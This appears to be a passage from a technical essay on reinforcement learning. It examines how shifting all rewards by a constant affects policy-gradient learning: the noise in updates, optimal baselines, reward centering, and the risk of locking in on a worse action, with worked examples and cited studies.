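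To see why the position of zero matters here, take an animal with three activities, X, Y and Z, worth 3, 2 and 1. It continues any activity with a positive value, and drops any activity with a negative value and picks one of the three at random. The values don't change and it learns nothing. Shifting all three values by the same constant has these effects:

| Shift (k) | Values of X, Y, Z | What the animal does | Long-run share of X |
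|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 1 | Keeps whichever activity it picks first | 100% if it picks X first, otherwise 0% |
| −2.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | Keeps picking until it lands on X, then stays | 100% |
| −4 | −1, −2, −3 | Never settles | 33.3% |

The gaps are the same in every row. However long they live, the animal that likes everything may stay on Z, and the animal that dislikes everything never stays with X.

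A real animal presumably leaves a poor activity sooner than a good one, rather than following a sharp cutoff. Suppose that at each moment it has a 10% chance of dropping Y or Z and a 9% chance of dropping X. It then stays with X for about 11 moments at a time on average and with each of the others for 10, so it spends 35.7% of its time on X. It finds every activity worth continuing for a while, and X slightly more so, but X never takes over. X would take over only if the animal learned, so that its chance of leaving X kept falling.

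Byrnes acknowledged under Ngo's note that run-and-tumble is still reinforcement learning. In his version, the animal compares an activity with a rough estimate of the reward it could expect from picking a new plan at random, rather than with a fixed zero. This estimate may vary with time and circumstances. With activities worth 3, 2 and 1, a random pick is worth 2 on average, so the animal should continue X and drop Z. If we add 10 to all three values, an accurate estimate rises to 12 and the animal does the same things.

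This concession brings Byrnes much closer to the commenter than his talk of deep differences suggests. The shift makes a difference to an animal only if its estimate lags behind or evolution has partly fixed it. Byrnes says the brain has innate circuits that produce negative valence in response to pain and positive valence in response to eating when hungry, so a completely flexible reference value seems unlikely. The commenter similarly suggested that reward and punishment may feel so different to people because evolution gave us a built-in baseline that was about right for our ancestors' lives, and we adjust it imperfectly to our own.

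The commenter and Byrnes are also discussing different stages of the process. The commenter's argument is about how an agent changes its scores after trying something. Byrnes distinguishes this learning from what the brain should do right now, and his series on valence is mainly about that immediate choice. An agent could in principle learn by a rule that ignores the zero point but act by one that depends on it.

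Experiments on real worms complicate the picture of random tumbling. *With navigating nematodes, scientists map out how brains implement behaviors* (MIT, 2026) describes work by Talya Kramer, Steven Flavell and colleagues on *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. They put worms in dishes with spots of attractive or unpleasant odours, then tracked their movements and the activity of more than 100 neurons. The worms turned at advantageous times and at well-chosen angles, and the activity of one neuron, SAA, predicted the direction of the coming turn. Removing tyramine, a signalling chemical, from another neuron largely disrupted both the sequence of neural activity and the worms' navigation.

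Bad news therefore helps these worms choose where to go, as well as prompting them to leave. Byrnes's claim about descent could still be true, because modern worms are not our ancestors and may have evolved better steering on top of an older mechanism. But if a worm with 302 neurons can choose a sensible direction to flee, we shouldn't assume that a human brain chooses its next thought blindly after an unappealing one.

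### Avoiding things does not tell you where to go

Another commenter on Ngo's note raised an argument, credited to Malcolm Ocean, that moving away from things can't aim at a target. The blog post *18. Positive Feedback is More Efficient Than Negative Feedback* (2025) gives a geometric version, which its author describes as a hasty recreation of something read elsewhere. In this version, a simple agent moves through a space containing a goal that attracts it strongly, but only at very short range. We can help the agent reach the goal by placing markers that attract it from any distance, or markers that repel it.

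One attracting marker is enough in any space, because we can put it on the goal, but repelling markers have to surround the goal. This takes two markers on a line, at least three or four in a plane, and, by the post's estimate, six to eight or more in three dimensions. In D dimensions, the estimate is easily 2D and more often something like 2^D, which for twenty dimensions is between 40 and about a million. The post then applies this to teaching, on the grounds that behaviour can vary in a great many ways and that it is quicker to show people what you want than to object to everything else.

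These counts are rough. Surrounding a goal in D dimensions takes at least D + 1 points, such as the four corners of a triangular pyramid in three dimensions, so twenty dimensions would take at least 21 markers. But surrounding the goal may not be enough. If the repulsion is inversely proportional to distance, halving when the distance doubles, then in three or more dimensions the combined push spreads outwards at every point. No number of repelling markers can then hold the agent in place, and it will stop only if it drifts close enough for the goal itself to capture it. These corrections don't change the basic claim that attraction directs an agent to a goal better than repulsion does.

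However, the argument assumes that whoever places the markers knows where the goal is. An agent learning by trial and error doesn't know this. Suppose one of its thousand actions is right. We could give it 1 for the right action and 0 for the others, or 0 for the right action and −1 for the others. Each try gives the agent the same information under both schemes, and the average update is the same. But if all the actions start with equal shares, the policy gradient under the first scheme changes nothing until the agent finds the right action, which takes a thousand tries on average. Under the second, the agent learns a little from every mistake.

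So the aiming argument gives a good reason to tell someone what to do, if you know what that is, instead of listing what not to do. It doesn't show that agents learn better from positive numbers than from negative ones. It does support Ngo's original idea about goals as models of the world, because a model of a place to reach gives a planner a destination, which a model of a place to avoid doesn't, since it leaves nearly everywhere open. A commenter on Turner's post drew a related distinction between wanting something, which leads an agent to produce plans, and not wanting something, which rules out some of the plans it has already produced.

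### A zero that means something

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory in which zero has a definite meaning, whereas in expected-utility theory it is arbitrary. Jeffrey assigned utilities to statements, such as "it will rain tomorrow", according to how good it would be to learn that they are true. Learning something you already know is neither good nor bad news, so it is natural to give a certain truth a utility of zero. One commenter on Ngo's note argued that this makes the difference between positive and negative meaningful after all.

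The main rule of the theory is that if two statements can't both be true, the utility of "one or the other" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Take a statement X and its negation, not X. One of them must be true, so "X or not X" is certain and has a utility of zero. This gives

P(X) × U(X) + P(not X) × U(not X) = 0

where P is probability and U is utility. Rearranging, we get

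U(not X) = −[P(X) / P(not X)] × U(X)

If a statement is good news, its negation must be bad news. How bad it is depends on the odds.

Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning a million dollars, and let each dollar be worth one unit of utility. The ticket is worth 1 on average. Winning would be 999,999 better than that, so the utility of "I win" is 999,999. The formula gives "I lose" a utility of only −1, because you were already almost certain to lose. With an even chance of winning 10 dollars, the two utilities would be 5 and −5.

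With the probabilities held fixed, only the unit of measurement is arbitrary, so it makes sense to call one piece of news twice as good or three times as bad as another. But adding a constant to the value of every outcome doesn't change how good or bad any piece of news is. If someone gives you 50 dollars whether or not you win, the ticket and the gift together are worth 51 dollars on average, but winning is still 999,999 dollars better than the average and losing is still 1 dollar worse. Jeffrey sets zero at the average value of what you currently expect, much as the policy gradient compares each reward with the agent's own average.

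The zero point also moves when your beliefs change. Once you know that you have lost, "I lost" is certain, so its utility is zero. Jeffrey's theory therefore gives "good news" and "bad news" a clear meaning without placing the ticket, or the loss, permanently above or below zero. It supports Byrnes insofar as he needs a meaningful reference value, and it supports the commenter's view that shifting all outcomes equally changes nothing once the reference value has shifted with them.

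### Where the views predict different things

Suppose two copies of a learner have the same options, but we shift every reward for one copy by the same amount, which leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged. The commenter expects both copies to end up behaving alike, though one may take longer, so it matters whether the extra time is a few more tries or more than any agent will get. The sceptic expects the copies to differ in how they treat options neither has tried, which experiments on learners that generalise can check. Byrnes's account implies that the copies will respond differently to a disappointing result as long as their reference values don't follow the shift. Whether those values follow it in people and animals is an empirical question.

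Two further disputes concern the agent that strengthens everything it tries. The first is whether early successes with a worse option can keep it from ever trying the better one again, or whether it always comes back eventually. The second is whether, once it finds the better option, a slight advantage keeps growing until the agent does almost nothing else, or levels off as it did for the animal that spent 35.7% of its time on X.

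## What a misplaced zero point costs in time

The commenter on Ngo's note accepted that an agent that moves towards everything will "take a lot longer" to learn the right thing, because shifting every reward leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates noisier. The delay depends on how far zero is from its best position and on the size of the gap the agent is trying to detect. The commenter's proof also contains a mistake, and correcting it shows that raising all the rewards can sometimes make learning less noisy.

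### Why the noise grows with the square of the shift

Take an agent with two actions. X has a share of p and a reward of a, while Y has a share of 1 − p and a lower reward of b. Leaving out the step size, trying X pushes X's score by a(1 − p), and trying Y pushes it by −bp. After we add k to both rewards, the two possible pushes are

(a + k)(1 − p) and −(b + k)p

Their average is p(1 − p)(a − b), whatever k is. This average is the signal, because it depends on which action is better. But k raises one push and lowers the other, so the distance between them is now k + a(1 − p) + bp. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely the pushes scatter. For a quantity with only two possible values, it is the product of their probabilities times the squared distance between them:

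variance = p(1 − p) × [k + a(1 − p) + bp]²

When k is large, the other terms in the brackets hardly matter and the variance is close to p(1 − p)k². The extra pushes from k cancel on average, but some imbalance usually remains after any given number of tries. That imbalance is proportional to k, and the variance depends on its square, which gives the k² term.

### A shift that makes learning less noisy

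The commenter's proof covers any number of actions. Let s be the push that a reward of 1 would give to a particular score. Adding k to every reward changes the variance of that score's push by

2k × average of (reward × s²) + k² × average of s²

According to the proof, both of these terms must be non-negative when rewards average zero and k is positive. The k² term is, because it contains only squares, but the term in k need not be. Trying a rare action moves the scores further than trying a common one, so s² gives rare actions extra weight. If the rare action is also the bad one, the weighted average can be negative even though the plain average is zero.

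For example, suppose X has a 90% share and a reward of 0.1, while Y has a 10% share and a reward of −0.9, so the average reward is zero. Trying X raises X's score by only 0.01, while trying Y raises it by 0.81. The agent therefore learns mostly from occasional large corrections. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) describes a similar problem in deep learning, where one rare and very bad action can disproportionately affect the direction of an update.

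With these numbers, the change in variance is −0.144k + 0.09k², which is negative for every k between 0 and 1.6. The table shows four shifts, and the signal is 0.09 in every row. The last column is the variance divided by the square of the signal. This is how many tries it takes for the noise in the average push to fall to the size of the signal, if we hold the shares fixed.

| Shift (k) | Rewards (X, Y) | Push on X's score from trying X | Push on X's score from trying Y | Variance | Tries until noise equals signal |
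|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, −0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.0576 | 7 |
| +0.8 | 0.9, −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | No noise |
| +5 | 5.1, 4.1 | 0.51 | −3.69 | 1.59 | 196 |
| −5 | −4.9, −5.9 | −0.49 | 5.31 | 3.03 | 374 |

After a shift of 0.8, trying X and trying Y change X's score by the same amount, which is the correct average. After a shift of 5, trying Y lowers X's score sharply, because the agent receives 4.1 for that mistake. On average the agent tries X nine times for each try of Y, but more than seven of those nine tries only make up for the one try of Y, so the net progress is small compared with the movements in both directions. The commenter is right that large shifts slow learning, but wrong that every positive shift away from an average of zero adds noise.

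### The best place for zero

Peter Dayan worked out the best baseline for two actions in 1990. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the result, which in the present notation is

best baseline = (1 − p)a + pb

This baseline is the average reward with the two shares swapped. In the example it equals 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.8, so subtracting it from every reward adds 0.8 to each. According to Weaver and Tao, Dayan found in experiments that this baseline worked better than the agent's ordinary average reward, which Richard Sutton had proposed in 1984 as the intuitive choice.

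The baseline that makes learning least noisy is close to the reward of whichever action the agent rarely chooses. Early on, when the agent seldom picks X, the best baseline is near X's reward, so Y's reward falls below it. Once the agent picks X most of the time, the best baseline is near Y's reward, so X's reward is above it. When it picks both equally often, the best baseline is the average of the two rewards.

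Dayan's formula always puts the baseline between the two rewards, so an agent's zero point is too low if it finds both actions rewarding and too high if it finds both unpleasant. The same is true with more actions, because the best baseline is still a weighted average of the rewards. In *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, Keane and Gao (2022) derive the general formula for the best baseline in tasks with many steps and compare it with the standard baseline, which is the total reward the agent expects from its current situation onwards. They show that the best baseline can be arbitrarily better, as in the example above, where it removes all the noise. But they find that the two baselines usually reduce the noise by similar amounts.

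The best baseline's advantage over the ordinary average also shrinks when actions have lasting consequences. Weaver and Tao study agents with a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. At 0.99, a reward one step later counts 99% as much as an immediate one, and a reward a hundred steps later about 37% as much. They prove that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. They also checked this on a system with three states, making 300 estimates of the gradient for each combination of baseline and discount factor. The best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average at 0.99. Subtracting the average is therefore a good rule for an agent that plans far ahead, even though it isn't quite the best one for a single choice between two actions.

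### From noisy pushes to lost time

An agent can't simply wait for noise to cancel over many tries, because the agent changes its policy after every try. As Niekum and Stone explain, noise makes a learner overshoot.

In the example, suppose the step size is 0.1 and the shares stay fixed as the pushes add up. With no shift, the signal catches up with the noise after 7 tries, when the noise has typically moved X's lead over Y by about 0.13. A move of that size against X would lower its share from 90% to 89%. With a shift of 5, the signal takes 196 tries to catch up, and by then the noise has typically moved the lead by about 3.5, which would cut X's share from 90% to 21% if it went against X. The shifted agent could limit the noise's effect to the unshifted agent's level by taking steps about 28 times smaller, but it would then take about 28 times as long to learn.

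This is the ratio of the two variances, so as a rough rule, the time an agent needs to reach a given level of reliability grows in proportion to the variance. The ratio of 28 assumes that each action always earns the same reward. If rewards vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, they add 0.09 to the variance wherever we put zero. The shift of 5 then multiplies the variance by 11 instead of 28, so a misplaced zero matters less when rewards are already unpredictable.

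It matters more when the gap is small. If zero is a distance m from the best baseline, the signal needs

m² / [p(1 − p) × gap²]

tries to match the noise from the shift. With even shares and m equal to 1, this is 400 tries for a gap of 0.1, 40,000 for a gap of 0.01 and 4 million for a gap of 0.001. So an agent that rewards X only slightly more than everything else is the one that suffers most from rewarding everything. A shift that hardly affects the choice between food and poison could hide the difference between two similar meals for longer than the agent lives.

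### What happens when we move every reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto ran a simple test of this for their textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent chose among ten actions a thousand times. For each version of the task, they drew each action's average reward from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 4 instead of the usual 0. Individual rewards varied around these averages by about the same amount. The agent used the softmax policy gradient with step sizes of 0.1 and 0.4, and its baseline was either its average reward so far or absent.

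The agent without a baseline chose the best action much less often. Raising the rewards by 4 made no difference to the agent with a baseline, because the baseline included the reward the agent had just received and so adjusted to the new level on the first try. Without a baseline, adding 4 to every reward makes the variance of each push about nine times as large when all ten actions have equal shares.

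Subtracting the average reward doesn't always speed up learning. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) also simulated an agent with ten actions, but started the best one with a share of only 2% or 3%. The best action eventually took over, but took longer when the agent used the average-reward baseline. They suggest that the baseline was close to the reward of the inferior action the agent kept choosing, so each try of the best action raised its score less. This can't be the whole explanation, because without the baseline each try of another action also lowers the best action's score more, and on average the two effects cancel. The difference must come from how individual updates vary, so less noise doesn't guarantee faster learning from a bad start.

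In a longer task, Weaver and Tao trained a simulated two-link robot to swing from a bar. The reward at each step was the height of the robot's tip above its lowest possible position, from 0 to 4 metres, so the robot was never punished. They trained 100 controllers with an average-reward baseline and 100 without. Apart from a few bad runs, those with the baseline reached an average height of just over 1.2 metres, as good as the best controller Weaver and Tao had designed by hand. Those without it reached that level much less reliably.

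Moving the zero point can also slow down agents that don't use a policy gradient. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. They studied continuing tasks, which never end, so a constant added to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. If the discount factor is g, adding c to every reward adds

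c + gc + g²c + … = c / (1 − g)

to every correct estimate. With c at 8 and g at 0.99, this is 800. The agent only needs the differences between estimates to choose well, but it has to learn the 800 separately for every action in every situation. While it does so, small errors in the 800 can hide the differences.

The constant can be large even in a task whose rewards we haven't shifted. Naik and colleagues give the example of a loop through three situations, where one move earns a reward of 3 and the other two earn 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the values of the three situations are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. If we first subtract the average reward of 1 from every reward, which Naik and colleagues call reward centering, the values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. The agent doesn't know the average in advance, so it estimates the average as it learns.

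In Naik and colleagues' main experiment, the agent managed a queue of jobs with four priorities. It could accept a job for a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8, or reject it for nothing. Accepting a job kept a server busy for a while. Naik and colleagues made five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. Ordinary Q-learning learned at substantially different rates in the five versions, but with centering it learned in much the same way in all of them. In the unshifted version, the typical size of ordinary Q-learning's estimates grew from about 5 at a discount factor of 0.5 to about 1,434 at 0.999. With centering, they never exceeded 0.51.

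In another task, the agent moved a crate to catch falling fruit, with a reward of 1 for a catch, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 2 from every reward made these −1, −3 and −2, so even a catch was punished, though less than the other outcomes. The shift changed the ordinary learner's performance considerably but barely affected the centred learner's. Naik and colleagues point out that ordinary Q-learning will still converge to the right answer when the agent keeps a separate estimate for each action in each situation. For such agents, they regard the zero point as a problem of learning speed, as does the commenter.

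Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, repeated the comparison with neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games. Their standard runs lasted three million steps for the robots and five million for the games. All five algorithms performed poorly when every reward included the same constant, and centering made them insensitive to it. These algorithms have no general guarantee of reaching the best policy, so we can't assume that a few million more steps would have closed the gap.

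### How long the guarantees allow

These experiments measured how slowly particular agents learned. The theorems about learning speed mostly give upper bounds, which guarantee that the agent will do no worse than some stated amount. An enormous upper bound may only mean that nobody has found a better proof. To prove that an agent is slow, we need a lower bound, which rules out anything faster.

The paper by Mei and colleagues contains an upper bound for the softmax policy gradient without a baseline. With a suitable constant step size, the agent's expected shortfall, compared with always choosing the best action, is at most C/t after t tries, where

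C = 80 × (number of actions)^1.5 × (reward range)³ / [(smallest difference)² × average of c²]

The reward range is the largest size a reward can have, positive or negative. The smallest difference is the smallest gap between the average rewards of any two actions. c is the lowest share the best action has during a run. It varies from run to run, and nobody knows it in advance.

If ten actions start with equal shares and have rewards between −1 and 1 that differ by at least 0.1, c is at most 0.1. C is then at least 25 million, so guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.01 takes at least 2.5 billion tries. Adding 5 to every reward raises the largest absolute reward from 1 to 6. The bound grows with the cube of that number, so it becomes 216 times as large, and the same guarantee takes about 550 billion tries.

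Mei and colleagues simulated agents that learned much faster, using a step size of 0.01, more than a thousand times the theorem's step size for the unshifted example. The agents started from equal shares, and their shortfall, averaged over ten runs of two million tries, fell to about a tenth whenever the number of tries rose tenfold. This agrees with the theorem's 1/t rate but doesn't support its huge constant.

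Tor Lattimore reports in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (March 2026) that Baudry and colleagues found a small flaw in the proof in 2025. He expects the corrected proof to allow somewhat larger losses, with the total growing as a power of the logarithm of the number of tries rather than as the logarithm itself.

Lattimore's own bound concerns regret, the total reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best action. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this agent too never receives a punishment. Let K be the number of actions and n the number of rounds. If the step size is at most

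(smallest gap)² / [120 × largest gap × log(nK)]

then the expected regret is at most a constant times K × log(n) × log(K) / (step size).

With ten actions, a smallest gap of 0.01, a largest gap of 1 and a million rounds, the step size can be at most 0.000000052, or about one twenty-millionth. The bound on regret is then about 6 billion without the constants in the proof and about 270 billion with them. But an agent that chose the worst action in every round would lose only a million, so the bound doesn't narrow the range of possible regret in this case.

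This is because a million steps of the size the theorem prescribes can change a score by at most 0.052. Even if the agent chose the best action every time and always received the maximum reward, that action's share would rise only from 10% to 10.5%. An agent using these steps would therefore still be choosing almost at random after a million rounds. An agent can take larger steps, and the simulations in *Small steps no more* converged within a million tries using steps of 1 and 10, though on an easier problem with only four actions and larger gaps.

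### Proofs that learning can be slow

But small steps are sometimes necessary. Lattimore also proved a lower bound for a continuous-time version of the algorithm. One action has an average reward of 1, another slightly less, and the rest 0. If the step size is a large enough multiple of the squared gap between the top two, the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds times the gap, even over long periods, as if the agent couldn't tell the top two apart.

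Suppose action X is worth 1, Y is worth 0.99 and eight other actions are worth 0. All ten start with shares of 10%, but a few lucky tries raise Y to 11%, with the extra percentage point coming from the eight bad actions. The average reward is now about 0.21, far below the rewards for X and Y. For each unit of step size, the average update raises X's score by 0.079 and Y's by 0.086. Y pulls further ahead, although X is better, because the policy gradient multiplies each update by the action's own share, and Y's accidental lead of one percentage point in share outweighs X's advantage of 0.01 in reward. With small enough steps, such accidents are rarer, and X and Y stay nearly level while the bad actions fade.

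The zero point doesn't affect these average updates, but it affects how often accidents happen. A badly placed zero makes each update noisier, so the agent needs even smaller steps to keep X and Y level. Even with a well-placed zero, a slight preference takes over very slowly because the steps have to be small. If the gap is a tenth as large and the steps have to be a hundredth as large, the growth equation for two actions implies that X needs a thousand times as many tries, instead of the ten times that the smaller gap alone would require.

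A bad start can also cause a long delay. Mei and colleagues prove that there is a problem in which the expected shortfall stays at or above 90% of the gap for a period inversely proportional to the best action's starting share, so halving that share doubles the period. In their simulations with starting shares of 2% and 3%, the agent went through long stretches like this, when it appeared to have stopped improving.

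In tasks with many decisions, these delays can multiply. Suppose a task has twenty decisions, and the right choice at each one is better only once the agent usually makes the right choice at the next. Until then, the wrong choice is better by the same amount. The agent has to learn the last decision first, and while it does, it learns to make the wrong choice at the one before. According to the growth equation, an action that has lost ground for a thousand tries needs another thousand to recover, so each decision takes about twice as long to learn as the one after it. If the last decision takes a thousand tries, the first takes about 524 million.

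Gen Li and colleagues proved in 2021 that the softmax policy gradient can take exponentially long in tasks with many steps. Their result holds even when the agent uses the exact average update, so neither bad luck nor a misplaced zero point causes the delay. An agent whose average update always points in the right direction can still need more time than any real agent will have.

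## Whether reinforcing everything can fix the wrong choice for good

The commenter on Ngo's note claimed that shifting every reward changes how long an agent takes to learn, but not what it ends up doing. *Small steps no more* proves this for the ordinary softmax policy gradient when the agent faces the same choice every time. But some other learning rules that also favour the best action on average can settle permanently on a worse one, and raising every reward makes this more likely.

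### How one try leads to the next

Suppose X earns 1.1, Y earns 1, and the agent happens to try Y first. Because the reward is positive, Y's share rises, so the agent is more likely to try Y again and raise its share further. The agent can only discover that X is better by trying it, and each try of Y makes that less likely. If we subtract 1.05 from both rewards, X earns 0.05 and Y earns −0.05. Trying Y then lowers Y's share, which makes the agent more likely to try X.

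Whether this loop can last forever depends on how quickly X's share falls while the agent tries only Y. If X's share is 1/2 on the first try, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, the chance of missing X every time is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 29%

If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of missing X on all of the first n tries is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1/(n + 1)

which approaches zero, so the agent is certain to try X eventually. The first list of shares adds up to 1, while the second grows without limit. In general, the agent can abandon X for good only if X's shares along such a run have a finite total. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, use this test to draw the line at 1/t, where t is the number of tries. If X's share falls no faster than that, the agent always comes back.

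### A rule that rewards success and ignores failure

One of the simplest rules that fails this test is linear reward-inaction. When an action succeeds, its share rises by a fixed fraction of the other action's share, and when it fails, nothing changes. This rule is the success-or-failure version of the Cross learning rule described earlier. Norman introduced it in mathematical psychology, and Shapiro and Narendra later developed it independently in engineering for simple machines called learning automata.

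Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, explain the rule with an investment fund run by two traders. Each day the investors check one trader, chosen with probability equal to that trader's share of the fund. If the day's results are outstanding, the investors move some of the other trader's share to the one they checked. Otherwise they do nothing, because they want to encourage the traders without upsetting them. The question is whether the better trader is certain to end up managing the whole fund.

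To estimate the answer, let p be X's share, h the step size, a the reward for X and b the slightly lower reward for Y. Suppose for now that each action always earns the same amount. Trying X raises p by ha(1 − p), and trying Y lowers it by hbp. With a gap of D, the average change per try is

hD × p(1 − p)

If m is the average of the two rewards and the gap is small, the average squared change is about

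h²m² × p(1 − p)

Dividing the first by the second gives

S = D / (hm²)

which measures how strongly the gap pulls compared with the randomness of the tries. The factor p(1 − p) has cancelled, so S is the same at every share.

Now treat the share as a diffusion, a continuous random motion with this average and this spread. Let F(p) be the chance of ending up on Y from a share of p. On average, one more try can't change that chance, which gives the equation F″ = −2S × F′. Since F is 1 when p is 0 and 0 when p is 1, the solution is

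F(p) = [exp(−2Sp) − exp(−2S)] / [1 − exp(−2S)]

and from an even start this simplifies to

chance of lock-in on Y = 1 / (1 + exp(S))

This is an approximation, and it is best when each step is small. With a step size of 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, it gives the following results:

| Rewards (X, Y) | Mean reward | S | Chance of lock-in on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.5 | 4 | 2% |
| 1.05, 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 27% |
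| 2.05, 1.95 | 2 | 0.25 | 44% |

The gap is the same in every row, and the average update always favours X. But the shift makes early luck matter more, and with rewards around 2 the outcome is close to a coin toss. Most of these agents try X at some point. With rewards of 1.05 and 0.95, the chance of never trying it is about 0.2%, so nearly all the failures come from agents that tried X and later drifted away.

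When X's advantage is small, the agent often ends up on Y. If the mean reward is 1 and the gap is 0.01, this happens about 47.5% of the time. One action still takes over when there is no gap, and Lamberton and colleagues prove that X's chance of taking over then equals its starting share. So with this rule, the fact that an action has taken over is very little evidence that it was better.

Unreliable rewards make lock-in more likely. In the fund, a reward is either 1 or 0, so the average of its square equals the probability of success, and that probability replaces m² in the formula. If the traders succeed 55% and 45% of the time, S is 2 and the fund goes to the worse trader in about 12% of cases. With steady rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, that happens in 2% of cases.

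The commenter could reply that the agent should take smaller steps. Since S depends on the square of the mean reward, an agent with rewards around 2 needs steps one sixteenth as large to get back to the 2% risk it had with rewards around 0.5. The shift then mostly just slows learning again. However, the agent has to choose the smaller step before it knows how large the gap is, and if it keeps the larger step, waiting longer won't help.

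### Steps that never fail

Smaller steps reduce the risk without removing it. Lamberton and colleagues prove that linear reward-inaction can settle permanently on the worse action at any constant step size, as long as that action sometimes succeeds, but that the risk approaches zero as the step size does. For success rates of 55% and 45%, equal starting probabilities and a step size of 0.01, their bound on the risk is about 11%. The diffusion approximation gives a risk of about two in a billion. Lamberton and colleagues don't know whether their bounds are the best possible.

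To remove the risk entirely, the steps have to keep shrinking. Lamberton and colleagues study step sizes of C/(n + C) on try n, where C is a constant. They prove that the better action always wins if C is at most

1 / (success rate of the worse action)

and that the worse one can win if C is any larger. We can see why from the test described earlier. If the agent tries only Y, X's share falls roughly like n raised to the power −(C × Y's success rate). These shares have a finite total exactly when C times the success rate is greater than 1.

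Where the agent ends up depends on more than the difference between the success rates. Suppose C is 2. If X succeeds 50% of the time and Y 40%, the limit on C is 2.5, and the agent always ends up on X. If we raise both success rates by 20 percentage points, the gap is still 10 points, but the limit falls to about 1.67, and the agent can now end up on Y.

Choosing C = 1 avoids the problem whatever the success rates are, because no success rate is above 100%. But X then takes over extremely slowly. With a gap of 0.1, even odds grow under the average motion to about n^0.1 after n tries, so X needs about 10^20 tries to reach a share of 99%.

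Lamberton and colleagues connect these shrinking steps with the Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour. Each draw makes its own colour more likely, but it also adds to the total, so each new ball makes up a smaller share of it. The proportion of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This corresponds to an agent with two equally good actions that always succeed. Early luck permanently affects how often the agent chooses each action, but neither action takes over.

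### Natural policy gradient

The natural policy gradient uses softmax scores, and on each try it changes only the score of the tried action, by

step size × reward / its share

Dividing by the share makes up for how rarely the agent tries an unpopular action, so on average this method moves as fast as the replicator equation.

With single tries, however, it can fail immediately. Suppose the shares start even, the step size is 1, Y earns 1, and the learner uses no baseline. There is a 50% chance that the agent tries Y first. Y's score then rises by 2 and its share becomes 88.1%. If the agent tries Y again, its share rises to 95.8%, and then to 98.5%. The chance of trying Y every time is

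50% × 88.1% × 95.8% × 98.5% × … ≈ 41%

Even if we leave out the division by the share, so that each try of Y adds just 1 to its score, the chance is still about 30%. The size of the reward for X doesn't affect this chance, because these agents never receive it.

Raising the reward for Y from 0.1 to 3 raises the chance of never trying X from about 0.2% to nearly 50%. At 3, the agent almost always keeps whichever action it tries first. If Y earns zero or less, trying it never strengthens it, so this kind of lock-in can't happen.

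Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested this with one action worth 1 and another worth 0. They used a baseline of −1, which has the same effect as adding 1 to both rewards. They ran 100 agents for 200 tries at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the agents converged to the worse action, from the smallest step size to the largest. They also prove that with any fixed baseline below 0, the agent can get stuck on the worse action permanently, whatever the step size. With a fixed baseline between 0 and 1, trying either action pushes the agent towards the better one, and the agent always converges to it.

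This can happen even though the average update favours X, because that average can depend on a try that may never come. Suppose X earns 2 and its share has fallen to 0.001%. With a step size of 1, a single try would raise X's score by 200,000. That try has a 0.001% chance of happening, so it contributes 2 to the average. The average update therefore remains correct even for an agent that is locked in. The commenter's proof is about this average, so it can't rule out permanent failure in a single run.

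### Why the ordinary policy gradient comes back

The ordinary softmax policy gradient has the same feedback loop, but its steps shrink as one action takes over, so the agent always returns to X, as the proof in *Small steps no more* shows. With two actions, after t tries of Y in a row, X's share is about

1 / (2 × step size × Y's reward × t)

A large reward for Y can therefore make the wait for X extremely long. The table shows an agent with a step size of 0.1 whose last 1,000 tries were all Y. The last column is the number of further tries it needs for an even chance of trying X.

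| Reward for Y | X's share | Further tries for an even chance of trying X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 150 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 3,000 |
| 20 | 0.025% | 15,000 |
| 50 | 0.01% | 1 million |

Multiplying the reward by 50 divides X's share by only about 50, but it multiplies the wait by several thousand, because X's share keeps falling while the agent waits. Once Y's reward reaches 5, every wait still ends, but the average wait is infinite because extremely long waits aren't rare enough to keep it finite.

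When the agent finally tries X, the large reward boosts X instead. If X earns 50.1 and Y earns 50, one try raises X's share from 0.01% to about 69%. So the agent can suddenly switch to X after a million tries of Y.

For this rule, the commenter is right that the shift changes only how long learning takes. In practice, the difference between learning slowly and never learning may not matter much. Chung and colleagues also prove that the ordinary rule converges to the better of two actions, but found that it could still stay stuck near the worse one when the baseline was negative.

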